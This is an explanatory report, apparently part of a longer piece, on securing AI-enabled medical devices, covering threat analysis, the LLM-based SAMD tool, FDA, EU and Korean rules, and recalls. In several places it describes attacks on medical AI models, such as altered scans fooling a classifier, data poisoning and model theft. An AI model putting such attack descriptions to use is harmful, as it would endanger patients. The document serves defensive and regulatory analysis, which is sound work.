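The usual advice for these devices is to change their surroundings, as the headline of Preuveneers's December interview puts it. Markatos recommends isolating them from the internet where possible, using firewalls to separate them from the rest of the network, and monitoring their traffic passively. Passive monitoring reads a copy of the traffic and sends nothing to the device, so it can't disturb old equipment. It suits medical devices fairly well because they behave predictably. For example, if a scanner has contacted the same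 two servers for ten years, a connection to a third is worth investigating.

Another option is virtual patching, in which a network device blocks traffic that tries to exploit a known flaw. The medical device keeps running and nobody has to change its software. But virtual patching can't stop an attack that doesn't cross the network, such as the one that used a USB device to take over GE HealthCare's ultrasound machine. It also depends on recognising the attack, which is difficult if nobody has yet discovered the flaw.

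*Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends a similar combination of separation, monitoring and blocking for flaws that AI will keep finding. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells network equipment. This advice is plausible, but it comes from experts and vendors, and none of them measures how many attacks it would stop on a hospital network.

A device whose model runs in the cloud can't be fully isolated, because it would stop working. The hospital can still limit its connections to the manufacturer's server. This blocks most outsiders, but not someone who has broken into that server.

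Medical devices used at home aren't protected by a hospital firewall. In 2008 Preuveneers published a design that used a mobile phone to help people manage diabetes. He now says the first assumption he would drop is that the phone is a trusted device, because it runs dozens of apps from other companies. For an insulin system, that is a reason to authenticate readings at the sensor and keep the dose limits in the pump, so that safe dosing doesn't depend on the phone alone.

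## How a device's security is assessed before and after sale

A manufacturer can build dose limits into an insulin pump much more easily while still designing it. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi wrote new software to fix security flaws in its infusion system, but about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Regulators therefore expect manufacturers to look for such flaws before sale.

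### Working backwards from the harm

Many safety methods start from the parts of a device. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list each component, the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), they start from the harm and work back to the decisions and commands that could cause it. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe five steps, shown in the table for IDx-DR, the retinal screening software. The entries are illustrative and do not come from its manufacturer.

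| Step | Example for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| 1. Losses: outcomes nobody can accept | A patient loses their sight to a disease that doctors could have treated |
| 2. Hazards: situations that could lead to a loss | The clinic believes a diseased eye is healthy |
| 3. Control actions: decisions or commands that steer the system | The software tells the clinic to refer the patient to a specialist, or to test again later |
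| 4. Unsafe conditions: when a control action creates a hazard | The software recommends a later test, but someone has altered the photograph |
| 5. Constraints: rules that prevent this | The software gives no result unless it can verify that the photograph is unaltered and belongs to this patient |

To meet this constraint, the camera would have to sign each photograph before sending it to the Windows computer supplied with the camera. IDx-DR's developer doesn't make the camera, so it would have to either persuade the camera's maker to add signatures or support a different camera model.

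Testing each component separately would miss this attack because each one works correctly. The camera takes a sharp photograph, the computer forwards the file it holds, and the model correctly classifies the picture it receives. The error lies in assuming that the model receives the same file the camera made. Mitra and colleagues argue that current methods concentrate on flaws in algorithms, hardware and software, and often overlook how an attacker could reach the model through a connected device.

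STPA-Sec is limited to what the analysts include in their diagram of the system. If they leave out a technician's laptop, they won't find an attack that starts there.

### Using a language model to find the attacks

Manufacturers usually know their product well enough to complete the first three steps. The last two need security expertise, which Hallajiyan and colleagues say is limited among developers of medical models. Their tool SAMD, published in May 2026, automates part of this work. It searches a device's documents for the technologies the system uses, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, and looks up the ten newest CVE entries for each. The language model GPT-4o then selects the flaws that could let an attacker feed the medical model false data and outlines how an attack might proceed.

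The researchers tried SAMD on five devices that the FDA had cleared:

| Device | Purpose | Flaws SAMD selected | Flaws the researchers confirmed | Attack scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
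| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing on video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

SAMD identified all 30 technologies named in the documents and listed no others, for a precision of 100%. It then selected 57 of 165 CVE entries. The researchers confirmed 36 of the 57, for a precision of 63.2%. The other 21 were false alarms, which waste an analyst's time but don't endanger anyone.

Missed flaws are more serious, and precision doesn't measure them. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 entries that SAMD had rejected and found none that were relevant. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If ten of the 108 had been relevant, SAMD would have found only 36 of 46 relevant flaws, or 78%, and a random sample of 22 would have missed all ten about 9% of the time.

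Neither check covers flaws that SAMD did not examine. Public documents omit some technologies (those for the five devices listed no firmware), and undiscovered flaws cannot be looked up. The limit of ten entries is a particular problem for medical equipment because hospitals keep it for so long. All but one of the 36 confirmed flaws dated from 2025, but an old Windows computer may also be exposed to flaws that are many years old.

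The paper reports 95.3% accuracy for attack scenarios. This is the average of the five percentages in the table, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. If every scenario counts equally, 32 of 36 were correct, or 89%. The researchers generated scenarios only for flaws they had already confirmed by hand. Without that step, they would also have generated scenarios for the 21 wrong warnings. If none of those were correct, the accuracy would have been 32 of 57, or 56%.

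Two other language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios. A scenario passed only if both models accepted every step. This rule is strict, but the two may share blind spots, since they were probably trained on much the same public writing about security. They assessed whether each step was consistent with the flaw and the device's description, which is easier than establishing that the attack would work, and nobody tried the attacks on a device.

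The researchers themselves graded only five scenarios, one for each device, and found 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps correct. The paper's entry for the IDx-DR scenario pairs Linux with CVE-2019-0708, a Windows flaw, though this may just be a labelling mistake. A better test would have security engineers grade a larger sample without seeing the language models' verdicts.

SAMD is still useful as a first pass because it is fast. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would need 5.5 hours to analyse IDx-DR, compared with about three minutes for SAMD. Their timings for each flaw imply nearly nine minutes, which is still far less than 5.5 hours. A manufacturer could rerun SAMD whenever new flaws appear. The researchers recommend that a person review the final results.

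### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. A company that wants to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The company must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and it must make updates available.

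The manufacturer must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including any open-source code. If the manufacturer shares this list with hospitals, they can check which products contain a flawed component, as they had to do in November 2026 for the Java flaw Java4Shell.

These duties arise when a company applies to the FDA. A device authorised in 2019 doesn't have to meet them unless its manufacturer applies again, for example to make a major change.

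The FDA explains what it expects in its cybersecurity guidance, the current version of which replaced the June 2025 version in February 2026. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that the new version adds no technical requirements. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, it mainly updates references to the FDA's quality rules, which had changed two days earlier to follow the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA's general cybersecurity page still listed the 2025 version after the update, so a manufacturer could easily consult the wrong one.

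The FDA's guidance is not law, and in the text that Innolitics reproduces, "should" means that something is recommended but not required. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to make sure they meet the FDA's expectations. The guidance also covers devices with no network connection, which makes sense because Nozomi Networks needed only a USB port to take over GE HealthCare's ultrasound machine.

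### Threats to the model itself

The FDA addresses attacks on models in a separate document, a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices. According to Mitra and colleagues, the threats it lists include data poisoning, model evasion (the use of adversarial examples), stealing a model, inferring its training data from its answers, and leaks of private data. It also lists overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones), bias and declining performance. These last three often arise by accident, so a developer who finds one may need to investigate whether somebody caused it deliberately.

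The draft has no formal force, and the FDA's page for it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marks it "Not for implementation". Finalising it was a second-tier goal for the FDA in fiscal 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027.

FDA reviewers seem to be asking about these threats already. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI-enabled devices since the draft appeared, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions were about products that don't connect to the internet, or for which the FDA had never requested security documents. HLC also attributes the change to CR515:2025, a report on the security of machine-learning devices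 that the FDA recognises. HLC gives no figures, and its account reflects the experience of companies that sought advice.

### Penetration tests as evidence

A threat analysis predicts how someone might attack a device, and in a penetration test skilled testers try to attack it. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers submit the test report, including who the testers were, how independent they were, what they tested, for how long, and what they found. In June 2026 the FDA used its cybersecurity page to publicise a white paper on good practice in penetration testing.

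Those details matter because "no serious findings" may only mean that the testers had too little time or access. Testers who examined only B. Braun's infusion pump would have missed the attack that began in its docking station. A conventional test may also leave out the AI model. Testers who fail to gain root access to a mammogram reader do not learn whether a slightly altered scan can fool it. A manufacturer needs evidence on both kinds of attack, preferably from tests of the complete system with its usual peripherals attached.

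A test result also applies only to the version tested. An operating system patch or a retrained model can introduce a new flaw, so the manufacturer may need to repeat part of the test after an update.

### What the public summaries reveal

The FDA publishes a short summary for many of the devices it authorises. Mitra and colleagues read the summaries for AI-enabled devices, using data up to April 2025, to see how manufacturers had assessed security. For over 65% of the devices, the summaries either omitted the method or described one the researchers considered inadequate. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common in recent years.

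This finding is weaker evidence of poor security than it may seem. A summary is much shorter than the full submission, which is confidential. UpDoc's summary, for example, contains few details of the cybersecurity documents that the company supplied. The 65% includes both manufacturers who may have done thorough work without describing it and manufacturers whose described methods fell short. The researchers who judged these methods "inadequate" are developing an alternative. Many of the devices also reached the market before section 524B took effect.

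The finding shows that outsiders usually can't tell how well a manufacturer has assessed a device. A hospital choosing between two products has to ask the manufacturers for their threat analyses and test reports. The FDA could make the comparison easier by requiring each summary to include the assessment method and the peripherals it covered. These details would reveal little to an attacker.

### Europe and South Korea

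In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most AI-enabled devices before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security during development and to specify the security measures their software needs to run safely.

The EU's AI Act makes legally binding the protections against attacks on AI models that the FDA has so far only recommended in a draft. The Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer must then take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

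South Korea has a separate law for these products, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect in January 2025 and includes rules on protection against electronic intrusion. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats AI in medical devices as "high-impact" and requires risk management and human oversight.

### A recall after sale

IntelePACS, made by Intelerad, is an image archive that collects, stores and displays scans from CT, ultrasound and other machines. Innolitics' *IntelePACS* records that the FDA cleared the product in May 2015, nearly eight years before section 524B took effect.

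Yesil reported in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (November 2026) that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the software to hijack an administrator's session, then alter or delete patients' studies and lock staff out. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, its middle category, which covers problems that might cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Yesil doesn't mention any attack that used the flaw.

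A recall does not always mean that hospitals have to return the product. In this case, hospitals could keep using IntelePACS, but Intelerad told them to restrict access while it developed a patch. For that period, the protection of patients depended on each hospital's own access controls, which inspectors elsewhere have often found incomplete. (An earlier recall, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025), concerned a calculation error and not security.)

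The recall also matters for AI-enabled devices that read scans from the archive. The notice goes to users of the archive, so the hospital has to work out which AI tools depend on the archive.

Similar flaws have affected GE HealthCare's image viewers. One recall concerned a flaw that could let an attacker discover login details meant for service staff and potentially manipulate patient data. The FDA gave the cause as "Software design", and an assessment before sale is supposed to find design flaws. Another recall concerned users' login details exposed on workstations. GE began that correction on 30 January 2026, and the FDA posted it on 16 March, according to Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*. A hospital that relied only on the FDA's database would have learned of the problem 45 days after the correction began.

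### Are the requirements proportionate?

Companies mostly object to the scope and overlap of the rules, not to security itself. The FDA had received 48 comments on its draft AI guidance when the comment period closed in April 2025. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover every kind of AI or only advanced ones. A broad scope is easier to justify on security grounds, because even a simple linear model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

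Surgical robots have prompted a similar dispute. Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its recent draft guidance on these robots and align the draft with the agency's other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Removing duplicate paperwork would not harm patients, but reducing the security work itself is harder to justify for a machine that can injure someone before a surgeon has time to react.

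In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the basic approach to rating risk in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI. It warns, however, that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Such delays can also harm patients whom a device would have helped.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong when the flaw is in the model, which a hospital can't inspect, but weaker when the flaw is in the hospital's network, which the developer doesn't control. On its cybersecurity page, the FDA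 makes both developers and hospitals responsible for protecting patients.

Mitra and colleagues, by contrast, consider even the established assessment methods insufficient for devices that depend on so many other products. Neither they nor the industry groups measure how many attacks the requirements prevent or what each one costs, so both rely largely on judgement.

The FDA may also review fewer devices before sale. Its *CDRH New* (2026) page lists a September notice about exempting some radiology software from premarket notification, the usual route to market. The notice covers software that helps detect or diagnose disease, or that moves urgent scans up the queue. About three-quarters of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. *An Overview of FDA's Guidance on Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* notes that the cybersecurity guidance may still apply to exempt devices.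 However, their manufacturers would no longer have to send the FDA a security assessment before sale.
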